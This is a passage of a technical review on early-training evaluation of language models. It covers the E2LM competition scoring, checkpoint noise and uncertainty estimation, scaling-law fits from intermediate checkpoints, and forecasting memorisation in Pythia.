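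MMLU with answer letters gave almost no usable information. Scores stayed near 25%, and the larger models did not consistently beat the smaller ones. Only the wide 3-billion-parameter model pulled clearly ahead, at around 180 billion tokens. On MMLU-var, the same checkpoints ranked by size, and the two architectures had distinguishable scores at each size. The organisers concluded that models early in training are poor at comparing labelled options but already give the right answer a higher probability when they only have to continue the text.

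That conclusion is plausible, because n-gram counts alone would not obviously rank the models correctly. But larger models also learn common scientific phrases better, which could raise their MMLU-var scores. Testing the models without the question would show how much of the improvement comes from knowing these phrases.

### How the judges scored entries

Each entry was a set of 100 to 15,000 questions with a scoring rule. Its total was a weighted sum:

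total = 0.5 × signal quality + 0.1 × ranking consistency + 0.4 × scientific compliance.

Signal quality is the average of two measures of how smoothly scores rise over the first 200 billion tokens of training. The first is the rank correlation between training time and score, with negative values set to zero. The second is how closely the score curve resembles itself a few checkpoints earlier. Rank correlation doesn't depend on the size of the gain. For example, it is 0.9 for five checkpoints that score 24%, 26%, 25%, 27% and 28%, and would still be 0.9 if the last score were 60%.

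To measure ranking consistency, the judges found which of the two architectures led on average between 100 and 200 billion tokens. They then computed the share of later checkpoints, from 220 billion to 1 trillion tokens, at which that architecture led, and averaged this share over the three sizes.

Scientific compliance compares two 1-billion-parameter models with the same architecture. One was trained on a mixture of educational web pages, code, mathematics and other curated text, and the other only on general web text. The more the first model outscores the second, the higher the scientific compliance.

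The organisers applied these criteria to existing benchmarks before the competition:

| Benchmark | Signal quality | Ranking consistency | Scientific compliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-var | 0.959 | 0.837 | 0.384 | 0.717 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.832 | 0.822 | 0.394 | 0.655 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.846 | 0.772 | 0.316 | 0.627 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 0.992 | 0.936 | 0.000 | 0.590 |
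| MMLU, answer letters | 0.285 | 0.574 | 0.400 | 0.360 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 0.227 | 0.402 | 0.049 | 0.173 |

MMLU has a slightly higher compliance score than MMLU-var, even though MMLU's curves are noisy. Compliance is an average over many checkpoints, so it may show a difference between two models that is hard to see at a single checkpoint.

SciQ's result is less impressive than it looks because the right answer appears word for word in the prompt for 82% of its questions. In one example, the passage includes the statement that certain compounds "are called oxidants", and the question is what these compounds are called. A model that has learned to copy can do well without knowing any chemistry, so the organisers checked entries for this kind of leakage and excluded the affected questions. They also used GPT-4o to classify every question as scientific or not, and sent entries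 to human reviewers if fewer than 80% of their questions were classified as scientific.

### What the winning teams did

TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a retrospective by the organisers and winners, reports that 128 teams registered but only 12 made a submission that passed the checks. The three winning entries it describes all used answer text instead of letters.

Team Morai replaced accuracy with the log-probability of the right answer minus the average log-probability of the wrong ones. Accuracy ignores any progress that doesn't change the top choice. In the invented photosynthesis question, suppose the total log-probability for "carbon dioxide" rises from −10.6 to −9.8. "Oxygen" still has the highest total at −9.0, so accuracy stays at zero, while Morai's score rises from −0.37 to +0.43. *Early Signals of Scientific Knowledge*, a winning entry with the same approach, aims to separate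 models that prefer scientific truths from models that are merely fluent, according to its abstract.

The model would make exactly the same gain in score without learning anything about plants if it learned to predict "dioxide" after "carbon" with a probability of 0.82 instead of 0.37. Subtracting each answer's log-probability without the question from its log-probability with the question would help remove this effect.

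Morai's metric alone scored 0.72, about the same as the MMLU-var baseline. Filtering the questions helped more. The team measured how much the probability of each question's right answer rose between the first and last available checkpoints, averaged over the six models, and kept the half with the largest increases. This raised the total to 0.801 and compliance from 0.4 to 0.6. The filter tended to remove questions with long answers.

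Team Noor also filtered MMLU-var. It kept all questions in subjects such as mathematics and physics, but kept questions in other sciences only if a language model classified them as scientific in all five trials. It then fitted a straight line to each question's confidence margin (the log-probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong answer) and discarded every question without an upward trend. The resulting curves were smoother than accuracy curves. *Early-Stage LLM Evaluation*, the best student solution, used the same kind of filtering.

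These filters are partly responsible for the rise in the curves, as Cheng and colleagues' rule for choosing tasks was. If a question's scores fluctuate at random, the fitted line still slopes upwards about half the time, and Noor's filter then keeps the question. Morai's filter may also have widened the gap in the compliance test, because it favours questions that the science-trained models learned. The hidden later checkpoints give some protection, but they come from the same runs. Choosing questions with one set of models and testing models from separate runs on them would be more convincing.

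Team Shaikespear compared many existing datasets. SciKnowEval, a scientific benchmark, had the highest total score at 0.76, followed closely by MMLU Pro, a harder version of MMLU, at 0.75 and MMLU at 0.73. A new set of university exam questions scored only 0.35, probably because many questions relied on notation defined elsewhere in the exam. Strict quality filtering left 6,180 of 15,858 MMLU questions and lowered the total score from 0.731 to 0.710. *Do you Know your Dataset?*, another winning entry, also studied which dataset properties make early evaluation work.

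Shaikespear also tried scoring by the average log-probability per token of the right answer. On MMLU Pro this gave 0.63, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. TII nevertheless concludes that confidence-based scores detected gradual progress better than accuracy. The results are compatible because Shaikespear's score doesn't compare the right answer with the wrong ones. It rises whenever the model gets better at predicting that kind of text, whether or not it has learned which answer is right. The team warns that the length and style of the text can distort such scores.

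### Noise between checkpoints

Single checkpoints can also give the wrong sign for a difference between two training methods. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) measured this for pre-pretraining in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*. Pre-pretraining is a short first phase on artificial sequences, like the one Cheng and colleagues used. In the main version, the model trained for 500 steps on sequences of interleaved brackets. They compared it with an otherwise identical model without this phase, at 0.5, 1 and 3 billion parameters and on four mixtures of training text. Each run then lasted 10,000 steps, or 21 billion tokens, with an evaluation every 1,000 steps.

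For the 0.5-billion-parameter model trained on the SmolLM3 data mixture, pre-pretraining improved the BLiMP score by 2.93 points at step 10,000. Its average effect over the six checkpoints from step 5,000 to step 10,000 was −0.28 points, with a standard deviation of 2.02, and it improved the score at only two of the six. Testing only the last checkpoint would have shown a clear gain that the other checkpoints don't support.

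This was not a rare case:

| Comparison over 12 combinations of size and data | BLiMP | Average of ten other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Sign changes between the last checkpoint and the average | 6 | 0 |
| Typical gap between the two estimates | 1.50 points | 0.54 points |
| Gains larger than their standard deviation | 1 | 10 |

Too few test items can't explain BLiMP's fluctuations, because random sampling of 67,000 independent pairs at 80% accuracy would give a standard error of only 0.15 points. But the pairs are not independent, since many share a template and the model's answers to them can change together. The fluctuations were largest in BLiMP's semantics tests, where the standard deviation over checkpoints averaged 5.7 points, compared with 0.9 in syntax. The ten other benchmarks, including HellaSwag and SciQ, cover different kinds of question, so their fluctuations are more likely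 to cancel out.

The last checkpoint also differs from the others because the learning rate drops during the final 1,000 steps. When Yamaguchi and colleagues left out that checkpoint and averaged steps 5,000 to 9,000, the smallest models' mean gain on the ten benchmarks fell from 0.83 to 0.64 points, but their main conclusions held.

### Averaging and stating uncertainty

To compare two runs, researchers should subtract their scores at each step and then average the differences, which cancels the upward trend that both runs share. If dₜ is the difference at checkpoint t, and there are n checkpoints, the estimate is the mean d̄ = Σdₜ / n, and the standard deviation s of the differences measures the fluctuation around it. Researchers should choose the window of checkpoints before they see the results, use the same window for every comparison, and report how the estimate changes with other windows.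 Yamaguchi and colleagues varied the start of the window from step 2,000 to step 7,000 and found that the gain on the ten benchmarks shifted by at most 0.3 points.

Yamaguchi and colleagues call a gain stable if d̄ is larger than s. The standard error, s/√n, measures the uncertainty of the mean d̄. In the BLiMP example, it is 2.02/√6 = 0.82, so a mean of −0.28 is well within the range expected if pre-pretraining has no effect. This standard error is probably too small, because neighbouring checkpoints of one run resemble each other. If the correlation between neighbouring differences is ρ and fades steadily with distance, n checkpoints contain roughly as much information as n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.5, six checkpoints contain roughly as much information as two independent ones, and the standard error rises to 1.43.

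Averaging over checkpoints within a run doesn't remove the differences between seeds. The same study gave the models a list of nouns and measured their loss on a text that repeats it. In one 3-billion-parameter run, pre-pretraining lowered this loss by 0.073 nats, with a standard deviation over checkpoints of 0.024, which easily meets the rule for a stable gain. With a second seed, pre-pretraining raised the loss by 0.014, and with a third it lowered the loss by 0.040. The mean reduction over the three seeds was 0.033, with a standard deviation of 0.044, so the effect in this configuration is uncertain. The reduction appeared in all 12 combinations of size and data in the main experiment, which is stronger evidence than the size of the effect in any one run.

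When several seeds are available, the uncertainty should be estimated from the spread between per-seed averages. With only one seed, it is better to say so than to present the spread over checkpoints as the total uncertainty.

Scores on a small benchmark can be noisy even if the model hardly changes between checkpoints. A model that guesses on 100 four-choice questions will usually score between 17% and 33%, while one that guesses on 14,042 will usually score between 24.3% and 25.7%.

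### Choosing tasks for an early signal

Teams that choose between datasets need a benchmark on which the candidates differ by more than the noise. HellaSwag is the smoothest benchmark in the E2LM comparison, and scores on it improved in all 12 of Yamaguchi and colleagues' comparisons, so it is a reasonable choice for detecting general progress in a small model. But in Yagoubi and colleagues' test, models trained on general web text and on the scientific mixture scored about the same on HellaSwag, so a team using only that benchmark would have had no reason to prefer the scientific mixture. MMLU-var clearly separated the two.

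One practical approach is to start with two training recipes that have a known difference, and keep only the tasks that detect it at the token budget planned for the experiments. This check should use several seeds, since a task that separates one pair of runs may only reflect a difference between seeds. The model's score on a task should also beat the question-free baseline before the task's curve counts as evidence of learning. The E2LM compliance test covers part of this approach, but the E2LM criteria give no credit for beating such a baseline.

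A smooth curve is useful but shouldn't be the main goal. Signal quality makes up half of the total E2LM score, which encourages entrants to discard questions that a model learns late or abruptly. Two architectures could eventually differ on some of those questions. The other risk is keeping a task because it gives the expected ranking. If the known recipes differ mainly in how much scientific text they contain, the selected tasks may be good at detecting scientific vocabulary but poor at detecting better reasoning.

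### Whether early rankings last

The E2LM results provide some support for using early rankings. TII reports that rankings on MMLU-var and ARC-Easy stayed largely the same from 200 billion to 1 trillion tokens, although not for every model size. On MMLU-var, consistency was 1.0 for both the 0.5- and the 3-billion-parameter pair, but 0.51 for the 1-billion-parameter pair. The average of 0.837 therefore combines two perfect results with one that is no better than a coin flip at each checkpoint. The 0.51 could mean that the two architectures were practically tied throughout or that one overtook the other about halfway.

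These figures come from only three pairs of runs, and the ranking within each pair also depends on the seed. Yagoubi and colleagues adapted their consistency measure from Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that the earlier FineTasks project had used to search more than 200 multilingual tasks for reliable ones. Such a correlation can show whether a benchmark orders many candidates correctly overall, but with two candidates it only shows whether the leader stays the same.

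Yamaguchi and colleagues provide a second test with longer runs of up to 100 billion tokens for the 3-billion-parameter models and 75.5 billion for a 7-billion-parameter model. Pre-pretraining was ahead on the average of the ten benchmarks at all 14 points they compared, so the early ranking held, but it was ahead on BLiMP at only four of those points. In one run, it trailed on BLiMP by 0.7 points at 84 billion tokens and by 15.5 at 100 billion, so noise between checkpoints doesn't disappear after the early phase.

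Even a correct early ranking can give a poor estimate of how much better one method is. On the Marin data mixture, the 3-billion-parameter model with pre-pretraining averaged 62.3% after 63 billion tokens, while the model without it averaged 62.0% after 84 billion. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that pre-pretraining saves at least 21 billion tokens. But that estimate depends on a difference of 0.3 points between two single checkpoints, and in their shorter runs one checkpoint typically differed from the average by 0.54 points. The direction of the effect is well supported, but the saving could be noticeably smaller or larger than 21 billion tokens.

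## Scaling laws and forecasts built on intermediate checkpoints

To decide how large a model to train and on how much text, developers need to predict results at scales they haven't tried yet. They use scaling laws for this, which are formulas that predict a model's loss from its size and its number of training tokens. The most widely used form comes from the 2022 work of Hoffmann and colleagues on a model called Chinchilla:

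L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β.

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The term with N is the loss due to the model's limited size, and the term with D is the loss due to limited data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. An earlier law, from Kaplan and colleagues in 2020, has no such term, so its predicted loss falls towards zero as the model and the data grow.

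A completed run gives one loss at one model size and one token count, but the formula has five unknown constants. *A Multi-Power Law for Loss Curve Prediction Across Learning Rate Schedules* (2025) estimates that fitting a law for one type of schedule takes more than ten full runs. A single long run with 20 checkpoints, however, gives 20 losses without extra training.

Intermediate checkpoints can mislead a scaling-law fit in two ways. The earliest ones, from when the model is mostly learning n-gram statistics, lie on a steeper part of the loss curve that gives little information about later progress. Any intermediate checkpoint also comes from an unfinished learning-rate schedule, so it may perform worse than a model from a completed run on the same number of tokens.

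### Extrapolating from the n-gram regime

Suppose that from step 1,000 on, the loss of one model follows

L(t) = 1.8 + 20 · t^(−0.4).

The loss is 3.06 at step 1,000, 2.30 at step 10,000 and 2.00 at step 100,000. At step 100, the model is still learning word frequencies and the loss is 6.5. The formula gives 4.97 there, so this checkpoint doesn't lie on the later curve.

A power law without a floor, L = a · t^(−b), multiplies the loss by the same factor for every tenfold increase in steps. Between steps 100 and 1,000, that factor is 3.06/6.5 = 0.471. Applying it twice more gives a predicted loss of 3.06 × 0.471² = 0.68 at step 100,000, where the true loss is 2.00. These losses correspond to typical probabilities of 51% and 14% for the right token. Fitting the same law through steps 1,000 and 10,000 gives a factor of 0.752 and a prediction of 1.73, which is much closer but still too low because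 the formula can't represent a curve that levels off at 1.8.

A law with a floor, L = E + B · t^(−β), has three unknowns, so fitting it takes at least three points. If the steps are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, each drop in the loss is a fixed fraction of the one before. Between steps 100, 1,000 and 10,000, the loss drops by 3.44 and then by 0.76, which is 22% as much. The next drop should therefore be 0.17, for a loss of 2.13 at step 100,000. All drops after step 10,000 add up to 0.215, so the fitted floor is 2.302 − 0.215 = 2.087. The model's actual loss falls below this floor before step 100,000.

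| Steps used in the fit | Floor | Predicted loss at step 30,000 | Predicted loss at step 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 and 1,000 | none | 1.01 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 and 10,000 | none | 2.01 | 1.73 |
| 100, 1,000 and 10,000 | 2.09 | 2.19 | 2.13 |
| 1,000, 3,000 and 9,000 | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.00 |
| True values | 1.80 | 2.12 | 2.00 |

Including the n-gram checkpoint makes the law without a floor far too optimistic and the law with a floor slightly too pessimistic. Adding a floor therefore reduces the error, but discarding early points is still necessary.

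The last fit is perfect only because the invented curve has exactly the fitted form and no noise. If the loss at step 3,000 were 0.03 too low, the same three-point fit would estimate a floor of 2.02 and predict a loss of 2.10 at step 100,000. If it were 0.03 too high, the estimated floor would be 1.30 and the prediction 1.87. A floor is hard to estimate from checkpoints where the loss is still well above it, so a real fit needs many more than three points.

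### EvoLM's test of unfinished schedules

*EvoLM* found that checkpoints taken 20 and 40 billion tokens into a 160-billion-token run did worse than completed runs of 20 and 40 billion tokens. At roughly a million tokens per step, those checkpoints come from about steps 19,000 and 38,000, far past the n-gram regime, so the comparison isolates the effect of the schedule.

The upstream score is the average accuracy on six multiple-choice benchmarks, including HellaSwag. For the mathematics tests, *EvoLM* first fine-tuned every model for one pass over 100,000 question–answer examples. Pass@16 is the percentage of problems for which at least one of 16 sampled answers is right.

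| Model | Upstream accuracy | MATH Level 1, Pass@16 | MATH Level 2, Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 billion tokens, completed run | 46.43 | 17.85 | 15.10 |
| 20 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 46.07 | 11.44 | 12.64 |
| 40 billion tokens, completed run | 49.38 | 17.96 | 14.88 |
| 40 billion tokens, intermediate checkpoint | 49.06 | 9.38 | 8.72 |

The upstream gaps are only 0.3 to 0.4 points, about as large as the noise between checkpoints in the previous section's benchmark scores. But on MATH Level 1, the 40-billion-token checkpoint solves about half as many problems as the completed run. A checkpoint can therefore look like an adequate substitute on the usual pretraining benchmarks and still poorly predict how a model will perform after fine-tuning.

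The trend across intermediate checkpoints is also wrong. Doubling the training tokens made almost no difference to the completed runs on either level, but the intermediate checkpoints got worse by 2 points on Level 1 and 4 points on Level 2. Someone who fitted a curve to the checkpoints would conclude that more pretraining harms mathematical ability.

The paper's explanation is that the checkpoints haven't gone through the learning-rate decay and data repetition of a completed run. Data repetition can't be the reason, because under the listed settings every run makes a single pass over the data, and the source corpus has about 1.3 trillion tokens. The missing decay is more plausible. Under the same settings, the learning rate falls along a cosine curve to a tenth of its peak, so the long run was still at 94% of the peak at 40 billion tokens.

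But the runs also differ in their warmup, which takes up the first 10% of each run. The long run warmed up for 16 billion tokens, so warmup made up 80% of the training before its 20-billion-token checkpoint, compared with 10% for the completed run. To separate the effects of warmup and decay, researchers could resume training from the checkpoints and let the learning rate decay over a short extra stretch. If most of the gap closed, decay would be the likely explanation. They could also train a 40-billion-token run with a 16-billion-token warmup.

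The size of the gap is uncertain because the paper reports standard errors for its main scaling experiments but not for this comparison. The checkpoints scored lower on every measure reported, including when the model gave only one answer per problem. However, these measures are not independent, and both checkpoints come from the same long run.

### Mixing completed runs and checkpoints

A fit can also go wrong if it mixes points from the middle and end of a schedule. Suppose that finishing the schedule lowers the loss of the invented model by 0.1, whatever the length of the run. A researcher takes the checkpoints at steps 1,000 and 3,000 from a long run and adds a completed 9,000-step run, whose loss is 2.22 instead of 2.32. The three-point fit now gives an impossible floor of −0.32 and predicts a loss of 1.54 for a completed run of 100,000 steps, when the correct value is 1.90. The fit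 overestimates how much extra training tokens help because it includes the drop in loss from the decay.

For this reason, *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) uses only one training protocol from a published collection with several schedules. This leaves 238 results to fit.

### The dispute over Kaplan's scaling law

Kaplan and colleagues concluded that the number of training tokens should grow as N^0.74, where N is the number of parameters. Under that rule, a model ten times larger needs only 5.5 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that tokens and parameters should grow roughly in proportion. The choice of rule affects how much text a model is trained on. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 per parameter, while Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter.

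According to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the disagreement arose because Kaplan's group extrapolated from early training dynamics instead of runs trained to convergence, which biased the result towards larger models trained for fewer steps.

This is probably too simple. *(Mis)Fitting* (Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer, 2025), which reviews 51 papers on scaling, summarises a 2024 re-examination by Porian and colleagues. They could produce either result by changing several choices together, including the warmup, the learning-rate decay, other training settings and which parameters to count. When Li and colleagues fitted scaling laws to Porian's data, leaving out the parameters of the embedding layer (which turns tokens into vectors) substantially changed the law.

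Sources also disagree about the role of decay. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2024) cites the same re-examination as a reason to doubt that a reliable law requires careful decay. Early checkpoints may have contributed to Kaplan's result, but the evidence doesn't show they were the main cause.

### Fits that use intermediate checkpoints successfully

Choshen's group collected losses from 485 models in more than 40 families, including Pythia, OPT and OLMo, to test whether checkpoints improve scaling-law forecasts. For each family, they fitted a scaling law to all sizes except the largest and used it to predict the largest model's loss. They measured the average absolute relative error, so a prediction of 2.2 for a true loss of 2.0 has an error of 10%.

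Laws fitted to checkpoints from throughout training generally predicted better than laws fitted only to the end of each run, but the earliest checkpoints made predictions worse. With every checkpoint included, the error for OPT and Pythia exceeded 15%. Excluding the first 10 billion tokens reduced it to between 4% and 10%. Excluding fewer tokens gave noisier results, and excluding more changed little. In Pythia, 10 billion tokens is about 4,800 steps, so this cutoff removes the whole n-gram regime and the warmup.

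An error of 4% is about the best we can expect from a scaling law, since the reported losses of identical models with different seeds vary by up to 3.5%. Such a law is useful for broad decisions, because assuming that the largest model will be no better than the best smaller one gives an error of about 18%. But doubling the training tokens of a 400-million-parameter model lowered its loss by only about 4%, so a law with an error of 10% can't reliably distinguish between two similar recipes.

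The test may also be too easy for laws fitted to intermediate checkpoints. The paper describes its targets as a few checkpoints near the end of training, but its formal definition includes every checkpoint from 30% of the run onwards, many of which also have unfinished learning-rate schedules. Such a law could then do well by predicting other intermediate checkpoints but predict the final loss less accurately. Choshen and colleagues acknowledge that they treated the learning-rate schedule as negligible and suggest including it in future formulas.

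Li and colleagues found that the benefit of using intermediate checkpoints was less reliable. They fitted laws to final checkpoints only, to all checkpoints, and to the checkpoints left after removing the first 10%, 20% or 50% of training. The laws that used intermediate checkpoints were sometimes more stable and closer to Chinchilla's, but this depended on other choices in the fit. Closeness to Chinchilla's law is also a weak test, because an attempt they describe to reproduce that law from Hoffmann's published data failed.

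The two findings are compatible because Choshen's group judged a law by the loss it predicts, while Li's group mostly compared the ratio of tokens to parameters it recommends. Different combinations of constants can predict nearly the same losses. In the first study, A and α rose and fell together across model families, as did B and β. Checkpoints may therefore be good enough to forecast the loss but still leave the best ratio uncertain.

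### Schedules that allow checkpoints to be reused

Developers can avoid most of the problem by choosing a warmup–stable–decay schedule in advance, which keeps the learning rate constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end. They can then start a short decay from any checkpoint in the constant phase to get a completed shorter run.

*Scaling Laws and Compute-Optimal Training Beyond Fixed Training Durations* (2024) uses one long training run per model size and branches off a short cooldown at each training length being studied. Separate runs of 10, 20 and 30 tokens per parameter would use 60 in total, while the single long run uses 30 plus the cooldowns. The paper reports saving half the time and computation.

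*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) uses the same idea for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network to process each token. The learning rate falls linearly to zero over the last 20% of tokens, and longer runs start from the checkpoints of shorter ones. The law's root-mean-square error was 0.0062 on the runs used to fit it and 0.0039 on 30 held-out runs. The held-out runs had the lowest loss, so they test whether the law predicts beyond the data it was fitted to, which is what developers need it for.

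The drop in loss during learning rate decay shows the effect of the decay only if nothing else changes. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) trained a Tamil language model for 43.5 billion tokens at a constant learning rate and then for 6.5 billion with decay. It also changed the data mix and doubled the training sequence length when the decay began. The loss fell, but, as the paper points out, the curve doesn't show how much each change contributed.

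Another solution is to include the learning rate in the formula. *A Multi-Power Law* does this because laws that ignore the rate give unreliable predictions during training. *Functional Scaling Laws in Kernel Regression* (2025) derives such a law from a simpler learning problem, fits it to the loss curves of models with 100 million to 1 billion parameters, and tests it on runs of 17,000 to 134,000 steps. These laws could in principle use checkpoints from ordinary cosine schedules, but both papers work with the average loss, so their laws don't protect against a gap like the one in EvoLM's mathematics scores.

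### Comparing models of different sizes

A scaling study usually includes models of several sizes, which can be in different n-gram phases at the same training step. Researchers can line up the models in several ways.

Comparing checkpoints at the same token count is the natural choice for a scaling law, because the law predicts loss from model size and token count. If the models share a batch size and learning rate schedule, they are also at the same learning rate. But one model may have left the n-gram regime while another is still in it, so a difference between them may only be a difference in timing.

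Even among completed runs, the ranking of model sizes can change with the number of training tokens. In EvoLM's experiments, the 1-billion-parameter model beat the 4-billion-parameter model on the upstream benchmarks after 80 billion tokens, 51.9% to 50.2%. After 160 billion, the larger model led 55.3% to 52.3%. A researcher with only the 80-billion-token results would have concluded that extra parameters don't help.

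Comparing models at the same loss controls for overall predictive ability, which is useful for testing whether size affects a particular skill. This comparison can't be used to study the loss itself, and a small model may never reach the loss that a large one reaches early in training.

Two models with the same loss can differ greatly in how much they would improve with more training. Suppose the loss floor is 1.5 and the size term in the scaling law is 0.6 for a small model and 0.2 for a large one. At a loss of 2.4, the data term is 0.3 for the small model and 0.7 for the large one. With a data exponent β of 0.4, the small model has trained on about eight times as many tokens. Doubling each model's tokens would lower the small model's loss by 0.07 and the large model's by 0.17.

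Researchers can instead compare checkpoints by phase. They choose a landmark, such as the step at which predictions are closest to unigram statistics, and measure training time in multiples of it. In the probing study by Wang and colleagues, that step was 256 for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model and 128 for the 1-billion-parameter one, so step 512 of the smaller model would correspond to step 256 of the larger.

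Matching checkpoints by n-gram behavior is the fairest way to compare models during the n-gram regime, but it requires n-gram counts and closely spaced checkpoints. It also compares models at different learning rates. Steps 256 and 512 both fall within Pythia's warmup, so a smaller model at step 512 has twice the learning rate of a larger model at step 256. The match gets worse later in training, because the larger models Michaelov and colleagues tested moved further away from short n-grams than the smaller ones. No single rescaling of training time aligns the full curves.

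A difference between sizes is more convincing if it appears under more than one of these alignments. If it appears under only one, the researchers should report which.

### Forecasting what a model will memorise

Developers may also want to forecast specific behaviours, such as whether a model will reproduce private information from its training data. Biderman, Prashanth and colleagues (2023) tested forecasts of this kind with Pythia in *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models*. They gave a model the first 32 tokens of a training sequence and had it generate the next 32, always choosing the most probable token. They counted the sequence as memorised if all 32 generated tokens matched the original.

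They then predicted which sequences the finished 12-billion-parameter model would memorise, using models that took less compute to train. These predictors were either smaller, fully trained Pythia models or earlier checkpoints of the 12-billion-parameter model. Precision is the share of the predictor's memorised sequences that the finished model also memorised. Recall is the share of the finished model's memorised sequences that the predictor also memorised.

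| Model used for the forecast | Approximate share of the final training computation | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 million parameters, finished | 0.6% | 0.956 | 0.197 |
| 1.4 billion, finished | 12% | 0.926 | 0.554 |
| 12 billion, 16% of training | 16% | 0.918 | 0.500 |
| 6.9 billion, finished | 58% | 0.884 | 0.795 |
| 12 billion, 58% of training | 58% | 0.911 | 0.711 |
| 12 billion, 86% of training | 86% | 0.943 | 0.916 |

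Recall matters most to a developer who wants to keep a model from memorising sensitive text. If the finished model memorises 1,000 sequences, a checkpoint at 16% of training has memorised only 500 of them. A sequence that the checkpoint has memorised will probably stay memorised, but the finished model may also memorise sequences that the checkpoint hasn't.

The finished 6.9-billion-parameter model had higher recall than the partly trained 12-billion-parameter model for about the same amount of computation. The two rows are not perfectly comparable, because the checkpoint figures cover only the first 23 million training sequences, which the earliest checkpoint had already seen. But in the paper's own comparison at equal computation, the smallest model that can use the whole budget also gives the best recall once that budget exceeds about 10% of the final run. An earlier draft reported much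 higher recall for the checkpoints because of an error in the analysis code, so anyone who cites these results should check the version.

Loss is much easier to forecast than memorisation. Choshen and colleagues found that a model's final loss can generally be estimated from about the first third of its training. The loss is an average over many tokens and changes smoothly, while memorisation of a sequence requires 32 correct tokens in a row. As with other exact-match scores, a small improvement per token can make a large difference. Raising the chance of getting each token right from 0.90 to 0.98 raises the chance of getting all 32 right from 3% to 52%. A sequence that looked safe can therefore be memorised late in training.

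The earliest checkpoint in this study had trained on 23 million sequences, about 22,000 steps, so the n-gram regime does not explain its low recall. A checkpoint that still generates mostly very common words would presumably have recall near zero. Frequency could also affect what counts as memorised. A model that continues a repeated phrase or a counting sequence for 32 tokens would count as having memorised the text, even though it might only have followed the pattern. Biderman and colleagues left open whether their definition is the right one and did not analyse the content of the sequences.

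### Which checkpoints to discard

It makes sense to first remove the warmup and the n-gram regime, using the phases measured in the run itself where possible. The cut of 10 billion tokens that worked for OPT and Pythia is a reasonable default for models of similar size and batch size. It would remove all of a 1-billion-token experiment, for which cutting the first 10% of training may be a better starting point. The remaining points should either all come from completed schedules or all come from constant-learning-rate stretches.

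Discarding early checkpoints also changes which ratios of tokens to parameters the fit covers. A cut at 10 billion tokens leaves a 1-billion-parameter model with ratios of 10 and above, and a 7-billion-parameter model with ratios of about 1.4 and above. When Li and colleagues used only runs with ratios of at most 18, the fitted optimum for large budgets was below 18, and when they used only runs with ratios of at least 22, it was above 22. If a law's optimal ratio is at the edge of the range it was fitted on, researchers need data beyond that edge before trusting it.

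One way to check the choice of cutoff is to repeat the fit with several cutoffs. In the invented example, a fit with a floor predicts 2.13 when it includes step 100 and 2.00 when it starts at step 1,000, and starting later would not change the prediction. With real data, the prediction should stop changing, apart from noise, once the cutoff is late enough. If it keeps drifting as the cutoff moves later, either the formula is wrong or the remaining data still include a change of stage.

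A stable prediction can still be wrong, so researchers should hold out the last part of the run to test the fit. A law without a floor, fitted to steps 1,000 and 10,000 of the invented run, predicts a loss of 2.01 at step 30,000, where the true loss is 2.12. This 5% error is an early sign of the 13% error at step 100,000. If researchers use this test to choose the cutoff, they need a separate test, such as the largest model, to measure the final error.

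The test should also extrapolate about as far as the real forecast. In one test, Choshen and colleagues took the size constants from other work and made predictions for the 175-billion-parameter OPT model from models of 8.7, 13 and 30 billion parameters. The errors were 37%, 25% and 15%, respectively. A law that predicts a model twice as large to within 4% may therefore do much worse on one 20 times as large. Most of the papers that Li and colleagues surveyed reported no meaningful validation of their laws, so readers often can't tell how far the predictions hold.
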